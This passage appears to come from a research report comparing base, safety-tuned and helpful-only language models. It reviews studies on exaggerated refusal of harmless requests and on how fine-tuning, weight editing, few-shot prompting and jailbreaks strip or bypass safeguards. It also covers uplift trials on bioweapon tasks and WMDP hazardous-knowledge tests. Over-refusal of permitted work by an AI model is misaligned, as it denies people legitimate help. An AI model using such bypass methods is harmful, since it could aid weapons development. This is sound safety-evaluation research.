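This safety training had little effect on general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000 of them. Its scores on two other standard tests changed by less than half a percentage point.

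The automatic harm scores are only useful for comparing models. Bianchi and colleagues found that their scoring model also rated replies to harmless instructions as harmful, because its training data contained only attacks. They fixed this by training a second version with ordinary helpful replies added, and its scores showed the same trend. The team also acknowledged that OpenAI's classifier may have favoured replies written in the style of OpenAI's own model.

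Models trained on harmful requests phrased as questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on requests phrased as instructions. Even the LLaMA model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a prejudiced claim, but it would still argue for the claim if told to.

The experiment does not include the untuned LLaMA or Falcon as a control, so it does not show that training on Alpaca made the models more harmful. It does show that the Alpaca-trained models lacked safety training and that a few hundred example refusals could supply much of it. The interpretability researchers who tested base models in 2024 found that the smaller LLaMA, untuned, refused about half of a different set of harmful requests. If the 44 unsafe replies out of 50 are typical, tuning may have removed many of those refusals. But the comparison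 is rough because the two tests used different prompts and scoring, so it only suggests that tuning made the model more harmful.

The refusals in ordinary instruction data can also reduce unsafe replies. Bianchi and colleagues examined Guanaco, an existing model trained on conversations that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project. Guanaco gave 24 unsafe replies out of 50, compared with 44 for the Alpaca-trained LLaMA, probably because some volunteers had written refusals. A developer can therefore unintentionally add some safety training, which makes a true helpful-only model harder to find.

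### Exaggerated refusal

More safety examples also made the models refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training data, LLaMA treated more than half of the XSTest prompts as dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues call this exaggerated safety. They suspected that the model learned to react to words like "kill", regardless of what the user wanted to kill, because the training data had too few harmless requests that looked harmful.

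*Refuse without Refusal* traced much of the problem to stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot". The researchers split each reply in 256 of the same safety examples into its stock refusal and the reason that followed, then trained four newer base models on different versions of these replies, along with 1,024 Alpaca examples. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while XSTest and OKTest contain harmless ones that look harmful.

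| Safety replies used in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Stock refusal only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

Dropping the stock phrase led the model to answer far more harmless requests and only slightly more harmful ones. Naming the act helped further, presumably because it tied the objection to the act instead of to a suspicious word. The judge for the harmless prompts counted partial or evasive answers as refusals, so a more lenient judge would have recorded fewer false refusals.

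Another experiment tested the link between stock refusals and individual words. The researchers trained models on replies that gave only reasons, but added a stock refusal whenever the request contained one chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88% when no reply had a stock refusal. Attaching stock refusals to other words left the figure at 88% or 90%. Starting every safety reply with a polite thank-you also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so repeating a phrase seems to cause some of these refusals regardless of what the phrase means.

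As the number of safety examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 48% to 16% when it learned from stock refusals alone, but only from 71% to 70% when it learned from reasons alone. Exaggerated refusal is therefore partly a result of how developers write the safety examples, and adding more of them need not make it worse, despite the trade-off in the LLaMA experiment.

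The same work helps to explain why Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with 69% of the AdvBench requests and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. On AdvBench, the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 7%, Gemma-2-9B with 3% and Qwen2.5-7B with 13%. When the researchers tuned Mistral's base model on the 256 replies that named the requested act, it complied with only 6% of AdvBench and 8% of MaliciousInstruct. It answered about as many of the harmless OKTest requests as Mistral's own version (85% against 84%), but fewer on XSTest (83% against 96%). Mistral could evidently have made its model refuse far more harmful requests without making it much less helpful. These results compare different kinds of tuning, so they do not show whether Mistral's own tuning made the model more compliant than its base.

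### Further training and unstable scores

Many people fine-tune an existing model for their own purposes, often on data with no safety examples. Training on Dolly had already undone much of the reduction in toxic text in several developers' models. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues looked for a similar effect on compliance. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on either Dolly or Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset and excluding safety-related questions. They ran each combination five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the chance elements of training.

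The test was SORRY-Bench, which has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A judge model classified each reply by whether it gave substantial help with the request. Compliance rose substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset and stayed high or kept rising as training continued.

The meaning of this result depends on which models the team started with. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but links to the pretrained versions, which are base models. If the links are right, the experiment has the control that Bianchi and colleagues lacked, and is fairly direct evidence that ordinary instruction data makes a base model comply with more harmful requests. Some of the increase would come from requests that the base model had met with rambling, but the amplification hypothesis predicts that too, since rambling is not an attempt to comply. If the description is right, the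 result shows only that further training weakened whatever safety the models had. Zhao and Dong (2025) did start from safety-tuned models in *Jinx*, where they published helpful-only versions of ten open-weight models. None of these versions refused more than 3% of 100 harmful requests.

Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Llama then complied with unsafe requests much less often than it did after training on the original answers. They concluded that the new content in the data caused most of the harm, rather than fine-tuning itself. The result would also make sense if Llama was a base model, because its own answers would often have been poor examples of following instructions.

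By contrast, after Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the same data through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspected that OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after fine-tuning, which would prevent outsiders from isolating the effect of the data.

Fine-tuning also made the safety scores less stable. In the most extreme case, Llama's compliance after four passes through Dolly ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed and on chance in generating the replies. This is a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 between models with the same training data and settings. Repeated tests of a single model also varied more after fine-tuning than before. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake a difference of this size for the effect of a better dataset or safety method.

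Replies that count as compliance can also differ greatly in content. When asked for insults to use at a family dinner, the Llama model trained on Dolly wrote a mild remark about the economy, which Perspective scored at 0.04 for toxicity. The Mistral model trained on the same data wrote a list of crude insults that scored 0.90. The judge model counted both replies as compliance.

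## How useful the harmful answers are

A compliance rate counts a vague attempt and a working plan the same, but someone who intends harm needs an answer that works. Actionability, which is how much an answer would help that person carry out the harm, has five parts.

Suppose someone asks how to forge a concert ticket. A relevant answer explains how to forge one rather than the history of ticketing. An accurate answer correctly describes how printers make the tickets, a specific one covers the features of that particular ticket, and a complete one includes every necessary step. To do more than save the user a web search, the answer also has to contain information they could not easily have found elsewhere.

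A harmful answer that fails in one respect can be useless even if it succeeds in others. Instructions with nine correct steps and one wrong one may produce nothing, however clearly the model writes them. A compliance rate measures at most whether answers are relevant, so it doesn't show how competent they are.

Each part also needs a different check. Any careful reader can judge relevance, but judging accuracy and completeness takes an expert or a question with a known answer. To measure what a model adds to other sources, researchers have to compare people who use it with people who don't. None of the studies below includes all of these checks on a base model.

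### Five scores from GPT-4

The most detailed study of base models' harmful answers is by Wang and colleagues. They tested five base models and their chat versions on 240 malicious questions, 30 in each of eight categories: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, fraud, physical harm, pornography, privacy and economic harm. Three of the pairs were Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and the other two were Chinese models with 7 billion.

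The base models received either the question alone or a few-shot prompt. The team tested the chat models only after fine-tuning them on harmful data to undo their safety tuning. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including depth (how well it supports its claims) and detail (whether it gives enough technical information to act on). The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B. URIAL is the few-shot prompt that describes a helpful and harmless assistant.

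| Llama-2-70B | Relevance | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, question only | 3.55 | 4.01 | 3.86 | 2.21 | 2.02 | 3.13 |
| Base, URIAL | 1.22 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.77 | 1.49 | 3.29 |
| Base, ordinary few-shot prompt | 4.72 | 4.30 | 4.47 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 3.71 |
| Base, the team's few-shot prompt | 4.22 | 4.97 | 4.85 | 3.65 | 3.30 | 4.20 |
| Chat, maliciously fine-tuned | 3.14 | 4.86 | 4.79 | 3.44 | 2.28 | 3.70 |

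The base model averaged 4.20 with the team's few-shot prompt and 3.13 with the question alone, while the maliciously fine-tuned chat model averaged 3.70. Few-shot prompting also scored higher than malicious fine-tuning for the other four base models. Wang and colleagues concluded that a base model can be as risky as one fine-tuned for malicious purposes, and that almost anyone could exploit it because few-shot prompting requires no training.

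The detail scores are lower than the averages suggest. A score of 5 means an answer contains enough technical detail to carry out the plan, and a score of 1 means it lacks the necessary details. Few-shot prompting raised the 70B model's score considerably, from 2.02 to 3.30, but this is still near the middle of the scale.

### Problems with the average

The averages can overstate how useful the answers are, as URIAL's row shows. Its relevance score of 1.22 means the model almost always refused or changed the subject, yet its average of 3.29 was higher than the same model's when given only the question. This can happen because GPT-4 scored each quality separately, and a polite refusal can be clear and contain no false statements.

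One published example shows how this happens. A user asked how to use fake accounts to manipulate search rankings, and a few-shot base model explained what such manipulation is, why it does damage and how to report it. GPT-4 gave the answer 1 for relevance, 1 for detail and 5 on every other measure, for an average of 3.4. That is higher than the plain 70B base model's average score, even though the answer was of no use to the user.

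Average scores only a little above 3 are weak evidence of danger, because a model that politely refused every request could reach that level. Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite scores above 3 in English, Chinese, German and French as evidence that few-shot prompting works across languages.

Averaging only relevance and detail gives a better idea of actionability. On that measure, the 70B base model scores 3.8 with the team's few-shot prompt, 3.6 with the ordinary one, 2.8 with the question alone and 1.4 with URIAL. The maliciously fine-tuned chat model falls to 2.7, about the same as the base model given only the question. The main result holds, since few-shot prompting still makes a base model's harmful answers much more useful, but the team's own prompt loses most of its lead over the ordinary one.

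The fine-tuned chat models were a fairly weak baseline. Their relevance score fell from 3.92 for the 7B model to 3.14 for the 70B model, which suggests that the largest one still often refused or evaded the question. They also received no worked examples, so the comparison reflects differences in prompting as well as in the models. The study has no results for chat models with their safety tuning intact, or for jailbroken ones (those tricked into answering by a prompt alone), so it can't show whether an attacker would do better with a base model or a jailbroken chat model.

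Factuality is the least certain of the five scores. The team revised its instructions to GPT-4, the judge, until people approved of 87.5% of its explanations, but no expert in malware or fraud checked whether the answers would work. With the team's few-shot prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 4.70 for factuality and Llama-2-70B scored 4.85. Either the questions were easy enough for a small model to answer correctly, or GPT-4 was rewarding confident, well-organised writing. Both are plausible, because many requests for hateful text or simple scams require little knowledge.

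### What bypassing a refusal costs

Research on jailbroken chat models shows more clearly that a model can comply with a harmful request without giving a useful answer. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated a published attack that had reportedly succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time, and found that most of the output was vacuous or incoherent. One answer looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full text contained nothing a bomb-maker could use.

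They built a test with 313 forbidden questions and a new scoring rule. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The multiplication prevents a polite refusal from getting points for clarity, which was possible under the five-part average. But a convincing reply with no specific content can still score 0.5, and a convincing falsehood can score 1.

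To check the rule, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate how useful 1,361 replies would be to a malicious user. Phrase matching overestimated the human score by 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, and a judge that checked only for refusals overestimated it by 0.35. The new rule was off by 0.01. Most of the attacks' apparent success came from replies that neither refused nor helped much.

The team suspected that the attacks themselves were making the models less capable. It tested this with 37 attacks on Dolphin, an open model whose maker had trained away its safety tuning. Dolphin would have answered harmful questions without an attack, so any fall in its score had to come from worse answers. The attacks that were best at making safety-tuned models comply tended to lower Dolphin's scores most, and they also tended to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on 171 harmless exam questions.

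This was only a tendency. The most effective single attacks still averaged about 0.74 on safety-tuned models, and an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 attacks for each question would have averaged at least 0.95.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided judge models altogether by using questions with known answers. They took Llama 3.1 models and made them refuse either biosecurity questions from WMDP or mathematics problems, through instructions or a short round of fine-tuning. They then applied eight kinds of attack and checked whether the answers were correct. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

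tax = (*A*<sub>original</sub> − *A*<sub>bypassed</sub>) / *A*<sub>original</sub>

*A*<sub>original</sub> is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and *A*<sub>bypassed</sub> is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack. Leaving out the refusals separates the quality of the answers from the attack's success rate.

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack. The 70B model originally solved 94% of a set of school mathematics problems. The most damaging attack on it reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The tax can't go as high on the biosecurity questions, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

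Attacks that got answers equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. The loss was no smaller in larger models, and it did not consistently grow with problem difficulty. Attacks that substantially rewrote the request reduced accuracy the most. Further fine-tuning to reverse the refusals reduced it only slightly, so the models that refused had evidently kept the ability to answer.

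These were artificial refusals of harmless questions, which might be removed with fewer side effects than a developer's own safety tuning. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drugs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's existing safeguards would reject them. Some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by up to 26%. To account for the strange wording, the team compared these results with those for problems about unicorns and magic potions.

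Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also provides some evidence from questions about real weapons. It describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, in which people tried to get past an early version of the company's classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Graders gave points for details that often appeared in a helpful-only model's answers. The answers that passed averaged 4.8 points across the questions, compared with 7.0 for the helpful-only model, and scored lower on seven of the eight.

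This probably exaggerates the loss. Anthropic points out that participants moved on to the next question as soon as they reached the pass mark, so they had no reason to look for more detail. The scoring also favours the helpful-only model, because its answers determined what earned points.

### What follows for base models

None of these experiments on bypassed refusals included a base model, but they suggest that a base model would avoid one source of lost accuracy. Most of the loss seems to come from disguising or rewriting the request, and someone using few-shot prompting with a base model can leave the request as it is. In the experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, an attack that used many worked examples largely preserved accuracy, although it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions in one test.

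Base models have no refusals to bypass, but they follow instructions poorly. Their answers also lose accuracy and completeness when the model drifts off the subject halfway through. The detail scores from Llama-2 suggest that few-shot prompting reduces this problem without eliminating it.

Researchers therefore don't yet know whether a base model or a jailbroken chat model gives more useful answers. They could find out by comparing base, helpful-only and safety-tuned versions of one model on questions with known answers, and applying several attacks to the safety-tuned version.

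### Accuracy multiplied by compliance

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tried to estimate how much danger safety tuning prevents. They compared tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their safeguards, either by fine-tuning the models or by editing the weights to suppress refusals.

They defined a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as:

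accuracy on WMDP × compliance with dangerous requests

The safety gap is the difference in this product between the stripped model and the original. The team measured accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions and compliance in biology on 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. A language model wrote those 283 questions, and the team has published no answers to them. The team took each multiple-choice answer from the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D, so that a model inclined to refuse still produced an answer.

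The Llama 3 models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and stripping the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% in the original models and reached 95% in some stripped ones. Accuracy multiplied by compliance therefore stayed below 0.05 for every original model except Llama-3.3-70B, which complied more often than the others. This product rose with size in the stripped models, and the safety gap between original and stripped models widened.

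If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests after stripping, for example, their scores would be about 0.52 and 0.81. But the formula counts correct guesses. A model that complied just as often but guessed every answer would get about 25% of the biology questions right and score 0.24. Correcting for guessing lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest model's from 85% to 80%, so the score would double from the smallest model to the largest, from 0.38 to 0.76. The gap may therefore grow faster with model size than the published measure suggests.

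Multiplying the two rates does not give the share of dangerous requests that a model answers correctly, because the two tests use different questions and a model that can pick a fact from a list may be unable to write a working protocol. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes.

In the paper's own quality test, a judge model rated answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Models whose safeguards had been stripped by fine-tuning typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. The loss was smaller in larger models, and editing the weights instead caused almost none. Since multiple-choice accuracy barely changed with either method, the safety gap formula would not reflect the decline in a stripped model's written answers.

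The widening gap also appeared in Qwen 2.5 and in chemistry. But these were all chat models, and FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, warns that the method may need adapting for base models. Stripped chat models are closer to helpful-only models than to base models. The study is good evidence of what safety tuning suppresses in a model already trained as an assistant, but it doesn't show how much of that capability someone could get from the base weights alone.

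### Trials with people

The last part of actionability is what a model adds to the sources a user already has, which researchers call uplift. Only a trial with people can measure it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only condition shows whether people using the model contributed anything or just passed on its output.

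Anthropic ran an early human uplift trial in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers it reviewed, which included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

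The group with Claude did notably better, and the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. Anthropic called the decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. With so few participants, one or two unusually able people could have changed the result considerably. The trial also tested planning, which is much easier than laboratory work.

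Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced is commonly used to carry genes in gene therapy.

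The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

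Because so few people finished, the main result is weak evidence that AI had no effect. The team had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' difficulties show that answers can meet some requirements of actionability but not others. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for another task they often made mistakes about the DNA sequences and materials that a novice could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text can only describe.

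*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Fifty-seven novices worked on questions from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Access to AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. This is about a 3.5-fold increase; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On three of the four test sets with expert results, novices with AI outperformed the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

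AI helped on every test set except a long virology design problem, where participants with AI scored 0.53 and those without it scored 0.58, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone in the study had received the scientific paper describing the underlying method, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the model's advantage. This fits the last part of actionability, since a model adds less when the user already has the best source. An accidental omission from the participants' instructions makes this result less reliable than the others.

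Comparing the two 2026 trials reveals little about safeguards. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work, using models with their safety classifiers switched off, and found little benefit. Zhang and colleagues tested written questions with the safeguards left on and found a large benefit. The difference in tasks explains these results much better than the difference in safeguards. The laboratory participants were also not necessarily using helpful-only models, because switching off the classifiers doesn't remove the refusals that developers train into a model.

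Zhang and colleagues argue that the safeguards in their study barely hindered anyone, because 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with them. But that figure comes from participants' written comments, and someone whose questions never triggered a safeguard would have had nothing to report. Many of the test questions were also less sensitive than a real attacker's would be. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested classifiers that blocked 72% of the prompts or answers in the Virology Capabilities Test, which the study also used. Only 11% of the study's participants used that model, so the 89.6% figure mostly reflects weaker protections.

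To isolate the effect of safeguards, a trial would randomly assign people to use the same model with or without them. Anthropic came closer to this in an internal uplift study of one jailbreak, a method for getting past its safeguards. It described the results as preliminary but said they added to the evidence that a successful jailbreak can make a model considerably less capable.

None of these trials gave participants a base model. Novices already had trouble getting good answers from assistants, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues the models often scored higher alone than with a novice using them. A base model also needs worked examples before it answers reliably, so it would probably help a novice less than a helpful-only model with the same knowledge. The difference might be much smaller for a user skilled at prompting or fine-tuning.

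## Tests of hazardous knowledge before and after safety tuning

The trials with human participants excluded base models, but multiple-choice tests of knowledge can include these models because choosing an answer from a list requires little skill at following instructions. In the few published comparisons, versions of the same model with and without safety tuning usually score within about three percentage points of each other on hazardous knowledge, although their refusal rates often differ by tens of points.

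### Proxy questions

Most of these comparisons use WMDP, the multiple-choice test of proxy questions. Academics and technical consultants wrote its questions, at a cost of more than $200,000 (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). An early draft had 4,157 questions. The published version has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, roughly 400 on chemistry and about 2,000 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, one of them correct.

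A public test with direct questions about how to make a weapon would help anyone trying to make one. Li and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into three levels of hazard: general science, specialist knowledge close to what is needed to make a weapon, and the dangerous details. WMDP's questions cover the middle level. A question might be about research that could lead to something dangerous, a subject closely related to a sensitive one, or a single component of an attack.

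At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. For biology and chemistry, two more experts judged whether each question revealed sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the whole set for compliance with US export controls.

The public questions are a useful proxy for hazardous knowledge only if scores on them rise and fall with that knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two chat models scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after training meant to make them forget the subject. This supports using the public questions as a proxy, but only for two models and one subject. The private questions were also written through the same process, so they may share any flaws in the public ones.

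The cybersecurity part tests skill as well as factual knowledge. In the early draft, about two-thirds of its questions were about finding and exploiting weaknesses, and many of these required reading program code or network traffic. The need for skill may be why GPT-4 scored 52% on cybersecurity but 82% on biology.

### Reading an answer from a model that refuses

The standard prompt is plain text, with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, followed by the question, the options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". Software compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

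Suppose a tuned model gives a probability of 90% to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", 6% to B, 2% to A, and 1% each to C and D. It would almost certainly refuse in a conversation, but in the test its answer is B, the most probable of the four letters. Dombrowski and colleagues read their models' answers this way, although WMDP questions are harmless and models seldom refuse them.

The method also works for base models. When a prompt lists the options and ends with "Answer:", a base model is likely to continue with a letter, so the tester doesn't need a chat template and can test the model zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt.

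Testers can't always get the probabilities a closed model assigns to the four answer letters, so they sometimes have to grade written answers instead. Training could also disrupt how a model ranks the letters without erasing the underlying facts. This matters most for methods designed to make models forget.

### What high and low scores mean

According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous. Making a weapon requires combining many facts in the right order and adapting when something goes wrong. WMDP tests the facts one at a time, so a model could know most of them and still be unable to produce a working plan.

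A high score may also reflect memorisation more than understanding. Li and colleagues wrote many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model might recognise a sentence from one of those papers without being able to apply it. WMDP has been public since 2024, so newer models may also have been trained on its questions.

Low scores are more informative, but only if the model can handle the format. A base model that can't follow the multiple-choice format would score about 25%, however much biology it had learned. Testers can check for this by giving the model harmless questions in the same format. If it does well on those and badly on WMDP, the low score is much more likely to reflect missing knowledge than trouble with the format.

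Guessing also inflates every score. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which rearranges to:

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 50% therefore corresponds to answering 33% of the questions without guessing. GPT-4's 82% on biology becomes about 75%, and its 52% on cybersecurity becomes 36%. The correction matters most near the bottom of the scale, where a rise in accuracy from 30% to 40% triples the share answered without guessing, from 7% to 20%.

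The formula treats every answer as either known or a blind guess, but models can often rule out an option or two. It also can't remove the effect of clues in the wording. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. The corrected score is still 28%, even though this method uses no knowledge of biology.

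### Questions that models can answer unseen

Question writers often make the correct option the longest, probably because they add details to make it strictly true. To test the biology questions for such clues, O'Brien and colleagues gave three language models only the four answer options for each question. The models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

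All three models got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right in this way. If each had guessed independently, they would all have been right on only about 20. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the result, since the training data of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, reportedly ended before WMDP came out.

O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. This is a sensible precaution, but it may also remove some questions that test real knowledge. If four options describe what a viral enzyme does and only one is true of any virus, a model that knows virology can pick it without seeing the question.

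The team's other subset takes away the list of options. Here the prompt contains only the question, and the software calculates how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation. Long answers have more tokens and so a lower total probability, which would put them at a disadvantage. The software therefore uses the average log probability per token:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

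where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of each token given the question and the tokens before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The researchers call this a cloze test. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

A model can't compare the answer options in a cloze test, so it can't pick one for being the longest or most carefully worded. But the test may underestimate knowledge, because a model that has learned the right answer might still assign a higher probability to a wrong one with more common phrasing.

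### Scores for base and tuned versions

O'Brien and colleagues ran all these tests on several public models, including two base models and their tuned versions. The table shows the percentage of the biology questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI separately tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and the Allen Institute called its version Tulu 3.

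| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned by Meta | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned as Tulu 3 | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |

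The choice of test affects the scores far more than tuning does. After correction for guessing, base OLMo 2 scores 56% on the full set, 44% on the robust subset and 24% on the cloze subset. The tuned version scores within about three points of the base model on each, with or without the correction.

The small differences look more like changes in test-taking than in knowledge. Tuned Gemma 3 got about 36 more questions right than its base version, but about 25 of these were shortcut questions, which make up less than a third of the test. Tuning evidently made it better at picking the answer that looks right. After tuning, OLMo 2 did slightly worse on the robust questions and slightly better on the cloze ones, whereas both scores should have fallen if tuning had erased its knowledge of biology.

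The two tuned versions of Llama 3.1 show a similar reversal. Meta's version scores about three points higher than the other on the full set but more than three points lower on the cloze test, although both started from the same base model. Different tuning recipes can thus shift a score by as much as the gap between a base model and its tuned version.

Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues directly measured the effect of practice on multiple-choice questions. They took a model they had trained from scratch without safety tuning and trained it further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents on general subjects, after removing documents containing terms linked to hazardous biology. The model's accuracy on the robust biology questions still rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. A second model, trained on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology, gained about the same amount.

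Familiarity with the format therefore adds roughly two points, at least for a model that had already seen a lot of it. Instruction data made up about 20% of the last phase of this model's training. An older base model that had seen only web text might gain more from practice, and instruction tuning would then appear to add knowledge that the model already had.

Tuning also often has only a small effect on scores in tests of harmless subjects, and it can raise or lower them. *LLMzSzŁ* (2025) compared nine base models with their tuned versions on Polish exam questions. Eight improved and one got worse. The changes ranged from −1.8 to +3.5 points and averaged just over one point.

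*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests knowledge of real-world statistics, found that tuned models matched or outperformed their base versions in all five families compared. The comparison excludes Microsoft's Phi-4 because, according to the paper, Microsoft withheld the base version over safety concerns. By contrast, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that base models outperformed their tuned versions in most categories of a mathematics benchmark.

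Based on their hazardous-knowledge scores, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 are unlikely to have lost a large share of their general biology knowledge during safety tuning, but these are only two families of small models. A test of about a thousand questions could also miss the loss of a few specific facts, which might be the ones an attacker needs.

### The same accuracy with different refusal rates

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI compared knowledge with refusal more directly. They took five of Meta's tuned Llama 3 models and fine-tuned each on a small private dataset to make an approximately helpful-only version. They tested both versions of each model on WMDP's multiple-choice chemistry questions. They also had GPT-4o rewrite these questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier had rated unsafe.

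| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy, safety-tuned | Multiple-choice accuracy, helpful-only | Open requests refused, safety-tuned | Open requests refused, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 23% | 74% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 29% | 84% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 52% | 80% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 64% | 46% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 66% | 64% | 21% |

The helpful-only versions scored within two points of the original models on accuracy, but their refusal rates were 38 to 81 points lower. On AdvBench, a broader set of harmful requests, the original models refused 69% to 99% of the time, while the helpful-only versions refused at most 6% of the time.

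The two smallest models scored 22% to 29%, close to guessing, so they had almost no measurable knowledge to preserve and add little to the evidence. After correction for guessing, the safety-tuned versions of the other three models appear to have the knowledge to answer 39% to 55% of the questions, and almost all of that knowledge remained when the refusals disappeared.

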